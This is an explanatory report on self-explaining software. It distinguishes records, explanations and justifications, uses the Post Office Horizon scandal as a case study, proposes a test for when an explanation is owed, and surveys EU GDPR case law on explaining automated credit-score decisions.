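# Software that can explain what it did and justify its decisions to non-specialists

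## What it means for software to explain itself

Self-explaining software can tell people why it did something. Most programs cannot do this. When a navigation system picks an odd route or an agency's program cuts a benefit, the person affected sees only the result. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s. The field is now usually called explainable AI, though plenty of the software that puzzles people contains no AI. In its demanding form, the problem is to give an answer that is both useful to an ordinary person and reliable enough for a court.

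### Records, explanations and justifications

This report distinguishes three terms that people blur in everyday speech. A *record* is the stored data about what a system received, did and produced, including its logs. An *explanation* is an account of what caused a particular past event or decision. A *justification* is an account of why a decision was right, given a rule and its purpose.

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a research seminar in Germany, gives the example of a driver heading home whose navigation system routes them off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity, over slower roads. The system had received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch it skipped. The log of traffic messages is the record, and "There was an accident on that stretch" is the explanation. A justification must also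 state that the system's job is to find the quickest way home and that the detour was quicker.

Any of these can exist without the others. The driver could have the whole message log and learn nothing from it, because it is too long and low-level for most drivers to read, although an engineer would find the answer in it at once. Miller (2017) argues more generally, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, that extracting and displaying a chain of causes leaves the viewer to construct the explanation.

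People often explain accidents without a record to support their explanations. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, some people blamed the distracted safety driver and others blamed the pedestrian for crossing where she did. A fault in the car was a third possibility. Gilpin pointed out in a talk that year, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, that outsiders had little besides a video, with no sensor data or view of the car's internal workings. One of the explanations may well have been correct, but nobody outside could show which.

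An explanation can also be complete without justifying anything. Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why", which are "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody designed them that way for a reason. Like a planet's roundness, a software bug has a cause, which an engineer may trace to a line of code, but no purpose that would justify it.

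The reverse case is more troubling. A justification says why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. An official who settles an application by tossing a coin can afterwards find a rule that fully supports the result, and give a justification that omits the coin toss. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, cites a warning from English legal scholarship that public bodies may offer retrospective justifications of this kind.

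Brandes also found records that carry no justification. Of 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, one per platform, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The figure is rough because a language model graded the statements and the author checked the grades, with no independent human coder. Under a stricter reading, it rises to 24. A wrong decision can still have a good record. If the record is full and true, a reviewer can use it to find the mistake.

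Not everyone separates explanation from justification this way. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, starts from the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, says that a justification describes whether something is reasonable, and that an explanation is a justification that also describes causes, context or consequences. Under this definition, every explanation includes a judgment of whether something is reasonable. That suits Gilpin's purpose of catching machine behaviour that makes no sense, but it is less suited to a dispute, where the two sides may agree completely about what happened and disagree about whether it was right. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, separate the two ideas, as Brandes does.

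### One event, or the system in general

"Explain" is also ambiguous between accounting for one thing a system did and describing how the system works. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that only 56 defined explainability, explicitly or implicitly. They propose their own definitions.

An *explanation of models*, also called a global explanation, describes a system's capabilities and limits. For the navigation system, it might be a page in the manual on how the program handles traffic messages and which roads it has no data for. An *explanation of behaviour*, or local explanation, concerns a specific outcome at a specific time. Beyer and colleagues require it to include the important features that led to the behaviour, at least one reason for it, and the steps that shaped it. They count "A occurred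 because of B, C and D" as an explanation, but not "Because of B, C and D" alone. *Self-explainability* is the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime.

That last definition uses both "runtime" and "self" broadly. "Runtime" covers everything from the moment of action to a forensic analysis long afterwards, and "self" allows a separate component to do the explaining, in which case it counts as part of a larger system. This breadth is useful because an explanation for a court will nearly always come after the event, and the component that made the decision need not be the one that explains it.

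A general description of a system cannot replace a local explanation of one decision. A car's manual is the same for every driver on every trip, so it cannot explain what was different about a particular trip. Success with one kind of explanation therefore does not establish success with the other. In September 2026, MIT AeroAstro reported that explanations from a system called CW-Net helped safety drivers on a private track predict more accurately what a vehicle would do, with similar results for non-experts in a larger simulation study. The explanations improved people's understanding of how the vehicle behaves, but the studies did not test whether anyone could establish why it did a particular thing on a particular occasion.

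Beyer and colleagues grade systems from Level 0, no explanation, to Level 5. At Level 2, a system recognises by itself that some behaviour needs explaining and supplies the explanation. Tailoring to different audiences begins at Level 3, and Level 5 includes answers to hypothetical "what if" questions. In the literature they collected, up to April 2025, no system that had been built went beyond Level 2. Because the scale ranks independence high, a system that explains only when asked stays at Level 1, however good its answers. For a person who already has a question, good answers arguably matter more than independence.

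### Why this rather than that

People seldom want every cause of an event. Drawing on a large body of research, Miller argues that they ask a *contrastive question*, "why this rather than that?". The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first version but not the second, since being hot would explain either action.

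A decision is easier to explain when the question contrasts it with an alternative. Suppose a program labels pictures of small creatures, and someone asks why it called one of them a beetle rather than a spider. The program can answer that the creature has six legs, while spiders have eight. It doesn't need to mention wings and eyes, which a full account of why the creature counts as a beetle would have to include. Lipton added that the fact (here, the beetle label) and the foil (the spider label) must have largely similar histories, so that the difference between them stands out.

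Some philosophers dispute that all why-questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some are about a plain fact, and that answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. They think people ask those questions out of curiosity, and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. On that account, a person asking about a surprising letter from an agency is asking a contrastive question, though a court may well want the unbroken chain too.

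People who ask why something happened often don't state the foil, the alternative they had in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports experiments on how listeners infer it, and the results support the view that they rely on what becomes salient once the outcome is known. The paper also raises the possibility that explainers favour contrasts for which they have a coherent answer. In software this would be a serious fault and hard to spot, because the system would correctly answer an easier question than the one the user meant. When the user can name the foil, it is safer for the software to ask for it.

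### Who is asking

By Greenyer and colleagues' definition, a representation of some information explains a thing to a target group if and only if any representative member of the group who processes it comes to understand the thing. A system is therefore explainable only to a particular group and about a particular thing. The definition depends on what "understand" means, which the seminar's participants leave to psychologists. Miller observes that a system meant to win trust might do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause. Such an explanation would pass a test of whether people feel they understand, so the account must also match what happened.

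A person affected by a decision needs to know whether to *contest* it, which means challenging it with grounds for having it changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which assumes that this person is a layperson, distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision. The gap between the two can be wide. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) left open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest will also serve for the review itself. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system, so the affected person also needs the justification in order to challenge it.

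An engineer wants to reproduce the failure, find the part responsible and repair it, which requires detail that would overwhelm a layperson. Gilpin gives two examples of explanations that fall short. An error message in the programming language Java can sometimes point to the fault, but only an expert can read it. Anyone can understand a car's check-engine light, but it indicates little more than that the driver might want to visit a mechanic.

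A court has to settle what happened between parties who disagree, so it needs an account that the other side can challenge. Gilpin notes that legal investigations depend on evidence, including explanations from the accused, and that complex machines could not supply this without substantial effort. A court may not always need the machine's own explanation. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that the detailed logs of modern machines can let a court infer who was at fault, much as the negligence rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets it infer fault from the circumstances of an accident. That inference depends heavily on the logs being accurate, and Brandes points out that any procedure that reads only the record will treat a true record and a false one of the same form alike. To tell them apart, a court needs outside evidence, such as a second record from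 a party that the decision-maker does not control.

### From expert systems to cars

People have wanted software to explain itself for about as long as practical AI has existed. Expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that captured specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, could show their reasoning. For example, the medical system MYCIN let users type WHY and HOW. According to Preece, researchers soon realised that developers wanted explanations to help them debug the program, while users wanted them to help decide whether to trust it. They also found that long chains of rules were hard to follow. In the early 1990s, the Explainable Expert Systems project also kept the reasoning behind a program's design and answered questions about it in dialogue.

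Machine learning then made explanation harder. A list of rules may help the reader, but the numerical weights inside a large neural network are unlikely to inform anyone. Interest in explanation revived as such systems spread.

In *The Car Can Explain!*, Sussman and Kagal at MIT considered this question for vehicles that a person and a machine drive together. They expected drivers to ask why the machine had suddenly taken over, and police, insurers and the people harmed to ask who or what was accountable after an accident. Explanations therefore had to be simple enough for a distracted driver to follow and, for legal accountability, backed by "rigorous and reliable detail". The project's method was to work out what happened on a trip from the log of the car's internal network, then use models of the car to explain why.

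Beyer and colleagues describe a trade-off in explanations generally between comprehensibility and completeness, where improving one tends to reduce the other. Sussman and Kagal ask for both, with a short account layered over the detail that supports it. This works only if the short account is actually based on that detail. A fluent summary written separately would satisfy the driver but fail in court.

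### A payment of zero

The same demands arise in an office, with no car in sight. Take an invented benefits agency that pays monthly support by a simple formula. A claimant gets 600, minus 30% of any income above 1,000. On an income of 1,400 the excess is 400, and 30% of that is 120, so the claimant gets 480:

600 − 0.30 × (1,400 − 1,000) = 480

In March the payroll feed, which brings pay data to the agency, delivers the same pay record twice. The claimant's recorded income becomes 2,800, and the formula gives a different result:

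600 − 0.30 × (2,800 − 1,000) = 60

The agency does not pay the 60 either, because it also uses a fraud score, which puts the payment on hold. The score comes from a learned model, a program whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. The claimant, whose real income for the month was 1,400, receives nothing and writes to ask why they got 0 and not 480.

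## When software owes someone an explanation

British sub-postmasters, who ran Post Office branches under contract, asked the same question as the claimant and waited almost two decades for a proper answer. In 2000 the Post Office put its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system operated by the technology company Fujitsu. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster responsible for the gap. Many paid the difference themselves, and some went to prison.

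In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, part of the civil case *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) examined whether the Horizon system could have been at fault. His findings cover how Horizon worked and how much each side could find out about it.

### How a shortfall appeared

Branches closed their books every four or five weeks. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock should be there at the end of each period from the opening amounts and the transactions it had recorded. The sub-postmaster counted what was actually there and typed it in. If the count was short by less than £150, the sub-postmaster had to put the difference in the till. They could pay a larger shortfall at once or, from 2005, ask the Post Office for time to pay. The branch could not trade in the next period until the sub-postmaster completed the statement for the current one.

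Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. A sub-postmaster could ring a helpline, but Horizon did not record the objection.

The figure could be badly wrong. In 2015, according to Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 to an outreach branch, a part-time service in a place such as a village hall. One piece of the program had failed to shut down another, so the delivery screen stayed up after the transfer, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. After three more presses, the books showed a transfer of £32,000, £24,000 more than had really moved.

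The Post Office corrected the known cases of this bug, and the sub-postmasters concerned did not have to pay. But neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu realised before late 2015 that a bug had caused them. Fujitsu then searched for others and found 112 possible occurrences over five years. The Post Office's own barrister pointed out that, from the outside, the bug looked exactly like a person entering the cash twice by mistake.

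### What each side could see

Sub-postmasters could look up individual transactions for only 42 days, later extended to 60. They could also print them on a till roll. One Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for a single busy day would be.

Some faults left nothing on the screen to look up. In 2010 a bug affected about 60 branches where someone cancelled closing the books and then went ahead in the same session. The discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts.

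The Post Office had its own management reports and could get the audit data through Fujitsu. The audit data was a full record that included every key pressed in the branch, and it was the obvious thing to check in a dispute. Yet the two sides' experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. Fujitsu charged for requests beyond a yearly allowance, but Fraser did not accept this as an excuse.

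In October 2012, management data indicated that the sub-postmaster in the village of Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied the reversal, and brought in a forensic accountant. When a Fujitsu engineer finally checked the audit data, it showed that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment.

Fujitsu held still more information in a log of known errors and more than 218,000 tickets that tracked problems and repairs. One employee wrote in February 2006 that one fault had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found no sign that anyone had told the sub-postmasters about it.

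Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, and an inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu had no logs of this privileged access from before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when somebody had logged on and off.

### What the court and the inquiry found

Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, "was not remotely robust". He found a material risk that the system had caused shortfalls in branches throughout 2000 to 2017. His *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, though some never affected branch accounts. The experts had agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs causing lasting discrepancies. Fraser did not decide who or what had caused the loss in any one claimant's branch, and he accepted that the version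 in use by 2019 was relatively robust.

A retired judge, Wyn Williams, then led a public inquiry, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. According to its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the first volume of the final report, from July 2025, covers human impact and compensation. It leaves blame to later volumes. Even so, Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs and that Post Office officials should have known, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. In mid-November 2026 the inquiry had still not published the remaining volumes, because it was giving the people it criticises a chance to respond.

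Around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, Lloyd reported in *Post Office scandal* in October 2026. City AM's account of volume 1 adds that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted escaped conviction, that some 236 people went to prison, and that the report linked 13 suicides to the scandal. The government department responsible for benefits also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the Horizon schemes had paid out about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, and puts the share of claims settled at 87%.

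Horizon may not have been the first Post Office program to do this. Some branches used an earlier one, Capture, between 1992 and 2000. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice, referred the theft convictions of Patricia Owen, a sub-postmaster, to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. In November 2026 it referred those of Narinder Aujla, its third Capture case.

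Aujla's experience closely resembles the later ones. According to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC*, he covered small losses with his own money. When the losses grew, the helpline told him to roll them over to the next week, and the total rose each time he did. He spent four months in prison and afterwards paid the Post Office £10,000 in instalments. In 1997, the year before Aujla's trial, a computing consultancy's report for Owen's solicitors had described several faults in Capture that users would not necessarily notice.

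Not every complaint about the old software meets the standard an appeal requires. Of 40 applications about pre-Horizon systems, the Commission has referred four and turned down 21, and is still reviewing 12.

### A missing explanation and a withheld one

An explanation feature would have helped with part of the harm Horizon caused, as a second bug from 2010 shows. Two counters in one branch booked in the same £410 pouch of coins within the same minute, much as the benefits agency's feed delivered the same pay record twice. Horizon had a check for duplicate entries, but a programmer had given the pouch's number the wrong name in the check, so it always came back empty and the second entry went through.

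Fujitsu's support note on the fault states that searching the transaction log "will prove that the Rem In has been duplicated" ("rem in" is Post Office jargon for booking cash in). A program could have run that search as soon as the sub-postmaster asked why the branch was £410 short. It would have found two entries with the same barcode. Nobody needed to understand the bug to see that the money had never existed. The Lepton dispute was just as easy to settle once somebody looked at the right data.

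In other cases, an explanation feature would have done harm. Where Fujitsu staff had inserted a transaction that looked like the sub-postmaster's own, a program working from the branch accounts would have wrongly attributed it to the sub-postmaster. A later investigator would have struggled to correct the error because the access logs recorded only log-on times.

People also knew things about Horizon that they did not pass on. Staff inside Fujitsu already understood the fault that had "been around for years". In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on a critic's claims about Horizon. The executive who ordered an urgent review cancelled it the same day, and redactions in the emails hide the reason. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, the Post Office denied during the litigation that the log of known errors existed, then called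 it irrelevant, then argued that it was Fujitsu's to disclose. Fujitsu had said that it no longer held old versions of the log, but about 5,000 of them turned up after the trial.

Mrs Stubbs, a sub-postmaster, said the Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation. The judge remarks in *Post Office Group Litigation* that, on the evidence at trial, the investigation amounted to Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

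No feature in the software would have forced these people to be candid, and the same two organisations would have decided what data the feature could use. It might still have made their silence less effective, because a sub-postmaster who could see two entries with one barcode would not have needed Fujitsu to point them out. Nobody can say how much of the harm each of the two causes did, because Fujitsu never kept full figures on how many reported shortfalls came from bugs. The courts made matters worse by presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless someone showed otherwise. As Solicitors Journal points out, sub-postmasters could hardly do that when the Post Office had not told them about the faults. Any duty to explain must therefore apply to the organisation as well as the software.

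### Why anyone would be owed an explanation

The most familiar argument is that explanations expose mistakes. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that an explanation lets people check whether a decision-maker used the right factors in the right way. The person affected is often the best person to check. The benefits claimant knows how many times their employer paid them in March, which is information the agency's program lacks. But the claimant has no reason to mention it until someone tells them that the program counted 2,800.

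An explanation also gives a person grounds to contest a decision. Without one, a sub-postmaster could only deny taking the money, as a guilty person would also do. Fraser found that sub-postmasters could not identify the causes of discrepancies without the co-operation of the Post Office, which was accusing them.

When nobody knows why something went wrong, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the problem. Some of Fujitsu's tickets ruled out user error in the text but were closed with a code that attributed the problem to the user. Police were still investigating the scandal in May 2026, when they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

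These arguments all apply when something may have gone wrong. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) offers one that also applies when nothing has. People live under institutions they did not choose and cannot easily leave, and they have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to those institutions and to act on them. This includes holding the institution to account for past decisions and planning ahead. For example, a claimant who knows the benefit formula can work out that earning another 100 above the threshold will reduce their support by 30, and can decide whether an extra shift is worth it instead of guessing from the monthly payment.

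### Do people meet the same standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics often demand more explanation from software than anyone expects from a human official. Nobody examines a judge's brain to understand a ruling, and people confidently give reasons for their choices that turn out not to be the real ones. The paper recommends asking software for the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of reasons and aims, rather than an account of its inner workings.

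An everyday reason is usually enough for planning one's life. The claimant choosing whether to work an extra shift needs to know the rule but not the code. Everyday reasons are much less useful for finding errors. "The branch is short because the recorded cash exceeds the counted cash" is a good everyday reason, but it would not have helped the people at Dalmellington discover that the cause was a screen that failed to close.

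There is a fair case for expecting more of software in that respect. A single bug reached about 60 branches, whereas an official's bad habit affects only that official's caseload. Software can also keep an exact record of its steps, which no official can do for their own thinking. If human decisions often go unexplained because explaining them is impossible, that is a poor reason to excuse software when explaining its decisions is only inconvenient.

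### Is accuracy enough?

London (2019) gives a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Patients were right to take both because there was good evidence that the drugs helped. If a hospital rejects a more accurate diagnostic program for one that is easier to explain, some patients will be worse off. On this view, hospitals should insist on careful testing.

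Preventing an error is better than explaining it, and Horizon offers some support for this. For years the lottery terminals in branches had no automatic feed into Horizon, and the Post Office had to correct the resulting mismatches by hand. After it automated the feed in 2012, the yearly value of those corrections fell from £4.5 million to under £1 million. The total had been dropping since 2007, so automation may not account for the whole fall.

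However, overall accuracy answers the wrong question once somebody stands accused. The Post Office's barrister suggested at trial that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon bug. Fraser disagreed, but suppose it were true. Take some invented numbers: in every 10,000 monthly accounts, a bug creates one shortfall, and theft or carelessness creates two. The software is then free of such errors 99.99% of the time. It is also to blame for one shortfall in three:

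1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33%

An organisation that blamed the sub-postmaster for every shortfall would be wrong in a third of cases, even if it quoted an accurate figure for the software's reliability. It needs to know how often the software is at fault when there is a shortfall, and finding that out means explaining individual shortfalls.

It also matters who measures the accuracy. London wants proper validation, and medicine has trials that test treatments by what happens to patients. The Post Office had nothing comparable. Fraser rejected the statistics Fujitsu drew from its ticket codes as wholly unreliable, because the codes were inaccurate. If an organisation records its software's errors as users' errors, its records will make the software look more accurate than it is.

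### Explaining the decision or the tool

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanation should apply to a decision and its consequences rather than to the tool used in making it. The same image classifier may sort holiday photographs or help select people for arrest, and only the second use calls for an explanation.

This seems right. Sub-postmasters needed to know why their branch was short in a particular month and why the Post Office thought that proved theft, not how databases work. But when a program's output is the only ground for a decision, as it often was in Horizon cases, an organisation can't explain the decision without explaining how the program produced that output.

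Robbins's "catch" is that people can check whether a learned model used acceptable considerations only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if they know that, they could write the rules themselves and would not need the model. This last step is weak, because the main purpose of a learned model is to find how much weight each consideration should get. A doctor may know that blood pressure is a proper thing to consider and a patient's surname is not, and still have no idea how much weight to give blood pressure.

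The catch still partly applies to the benefits agency. The agency can compute the payment from a one-line formula that anyone can check. It uses the learned model only to decide whom to suspect, but it withholds a month's income based on the result. If nobody at the agency can say what would justify suspicion, the agency should doubt whether the score ought to stop a payment at all.

### Cost and gaming

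Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that explanations cost money and that building them in can slow development or expose trade secrets, so they recommend asking for explanations only where the benefit warrants it. The Post Office made over 100,000 manual corrections to branch accounts every year from 2006, and each request for audit data beyond the allowance cost it hundreds of pounds. Checking every correction at a notional £200 each would have cost £20 million a year, which the claimants' own expert agreed was out of the question.

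Under Fraser's solution, the Post Office could make most corrections from its ordinary reports, but it should have consulted the audit data whenever a sub-postmaster disputed the accounts, and certainly before suspending or prosecuting anyone. Giving explanations only to people who ask for them avoids most of the expense, provided the data is still available when they ask.

Gaming is a more serious worry for some kinds of decision. If an agency publishes what raises a fraud score, fraudsters will learn what to avoid. But a claimant cannot cheat the agency by learning that it counted their wages twice, and it matters little if people respond to a published income rule by reporting their income correctly. The danger is greatest when an explanation reveals indirect signs that are easy to fake, such as the time of day someone files a claim. The agency has a case for keeping those details from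 the public, but a much weaker one for keeping them from an independent reviewer who could check a disputed score.

### A test for when an explanation is owed

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe three conditions under which people generally expect an explanation: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. Putting rough numbers on these ideas gives a practical test. An explanation is worth providing when

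*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that this decision is wrong, *L* is what the person loses if it is, *r* is the chance that an explanation would lead to a remedy, and *c* is the cost of giving one.

*p* rises sharply once a person objects. When sub-postmasters disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, 23% of the disputed corrections proved wrong, a higher rate than anyone would expect among corrections in general. Suppose that about 20% of the payments claimants question at the benefits agency are also wrong, and that an explanation would get half of those errors corrected. For the claimant who lost 480, the explanation is worth 0.2 × 480 × 0.5 = 48. For a routine payment with the same amount at stake and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, it is worth 0.24. The agency need not send everyone a full explanation every month, but it should have one ready for those who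 ask.

The formula should not weigh losses such as prison or a ruined livelihood against administrative costs. For those losses, the organisation owes an explanation whatever it costs. It also owes the explanation before it acts, because later remedies are so poor. Aujla, for example, served his sentence nearly three decades before the Commission referred his case.

If the remedy term, *r*, were a person's current chance of redress, an agency could escape its duty to explain by abolishing appeals. *r* should therefore represent the remedies a person ought to have. It can reasonably be low when the agency has already found the error and refunded the money, and a short notice is then enough.

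The formula doesn't cover Vredenburgh's argument about planning, because that argument holds even when *p* is zero. It supports publishing the general rules that people have to live under, which takes little effort. Whether someone is owed an explanation of a particular decision still depends on the test.

The claimant easily meets the test. Losing a month's support is serious, the agency can still pay it, and there was reason to suspect an error before anyone complained, because the recorded income was exactly double a single pay record. The agency owes the claimant separate explanations of the duplicate record and the fraud hold, because correcting the income to 1,400 would restore the calculated payment to 480, but the hold would still block it.

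## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The claimant's legal right to those explanations depends on where they live and what kind of decision they ask about. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2016 law on personal data. Courts have interpreted the right largely in disputes over credit scores.

### Which decisions trigger the duty

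Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone may also ask an organisation whether it makes decisions of this kind about them. If it does, it must supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for that person. The organisation normally has a month to answer.

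If the benefits agency were in the EU, its March decision would almost certainly qualify, because a program calculated the payment and it was then stopped because of a score, with no official involved. The agency would probably argue that a law authorises it to work this way, but it would still have to explain the logic.

Credit agencies had a better argument, because they produce scores and leave the lending decisions to others. SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, used it against a woman who had been refused a loan. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court handling her case saw that accepting this argument would leave her with no one to explain the refusal,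 because SCHUFA would not have to and the lender had not seen the calculation.

The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so Article 22 protects people who have never invoked it.

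The ruling left rejected applicants to prove that the lender relied on the score, though only the lender knows whether it did. In *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), the OLG Nürnberg, a German appeal court, put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. It did not require the credit agency to help, because the agency has no access to its clients' decision-making either.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), was also strict in a judgment of June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he first asked for his information in April 2021. A lower court found that a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The higher court also required a finding that a particular decision had actually been made about him and had affected him significantly.

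Germany's Federal Court of Justice chose an easier test in four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. Claimants must still show that the score was decisive, but they can do so indirectly. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), they need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, came at around the same time. The court then presumes the score was decisive.

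Martin Baumann of the privacy group noyb still objected, in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, that requiring people to show harm first gradually erodes the right. His objection has force for people who want to plan ahead, since someone hoping to improve their score before applying for a mortgage has no refusal to cite as harm.

A change to Germany's data protection act takes effect on 20 November 2026. inSüdthüringen's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* says it requires credit agencies to disclose on request every score they calculated in the past twelve months, the data they used and the criteria that influenced the score most. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) notes that this duty applies whether or not the person was refused a loan or tenancy.

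### What the answer must include

In the leading case on the content of explanations, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. When the customer, known in the court papers as CK, asked how the agency had reached that view, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which indicated very good credit and so could not explain the refusal.

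A court in Vienna had to decide what the agency still had to disclose to CK, and appointed an expert to help. The expert wanted her to receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also give her scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

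The EU court set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave in their case. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used. The complexity of the process does not excuse the organisation from this duty.

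Under this standard, sending someone a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail, because few people could follow the description. For profiling like CK's, the Court of Justice suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, an account of what would have had to be different to change the outcome.

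The benefits agency could easily write a counterfactual explanation for the payment calculation: had the recorded income been 1,400 instead of 2,800, the program would have calculated 480 instead of 60. The claimant would see at once that the income was wrong, but not where the error came from. Another part of Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data, which would show the same pay record twice. The Court of Justice likewise placed the right to check one's data under general access, not under the right to an explanation.

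The word "actually" matters most for CK, whose explanation did not fit what had happened to her. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain why her real profile differed from the one it had described. The Court did not adopt the expert's plan for letting her check the answer against other people's scores. A person in CK's position can therefore expect an account they understand, but may have to rely on a regulator or court to establish that it is true.

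Software must be able to identify which data and which rule it used for a particular person on a particular date, and it must base its explanation on that run.

### Trade secrets

In 2014 a German company could still refuse to explain a credit score by calling its method secret. *Die Schufa-Formel bleibt geheim* (Die Zeit, 2014) reports that the Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA withhold its formula from a woman who had needed three attempts to finance a car because SCHUFA had confused her with someone else. The law already required credit agencies to explain, case by case and in generally understandable form, how scores came about.

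Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret.

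German courts then began ordering disclosure. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight. The court rejected secrecy as a defence and accepted that a person's feeling of powerlessness could justify damages. In October 2025 the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell four people how it had weighted its main criteria.

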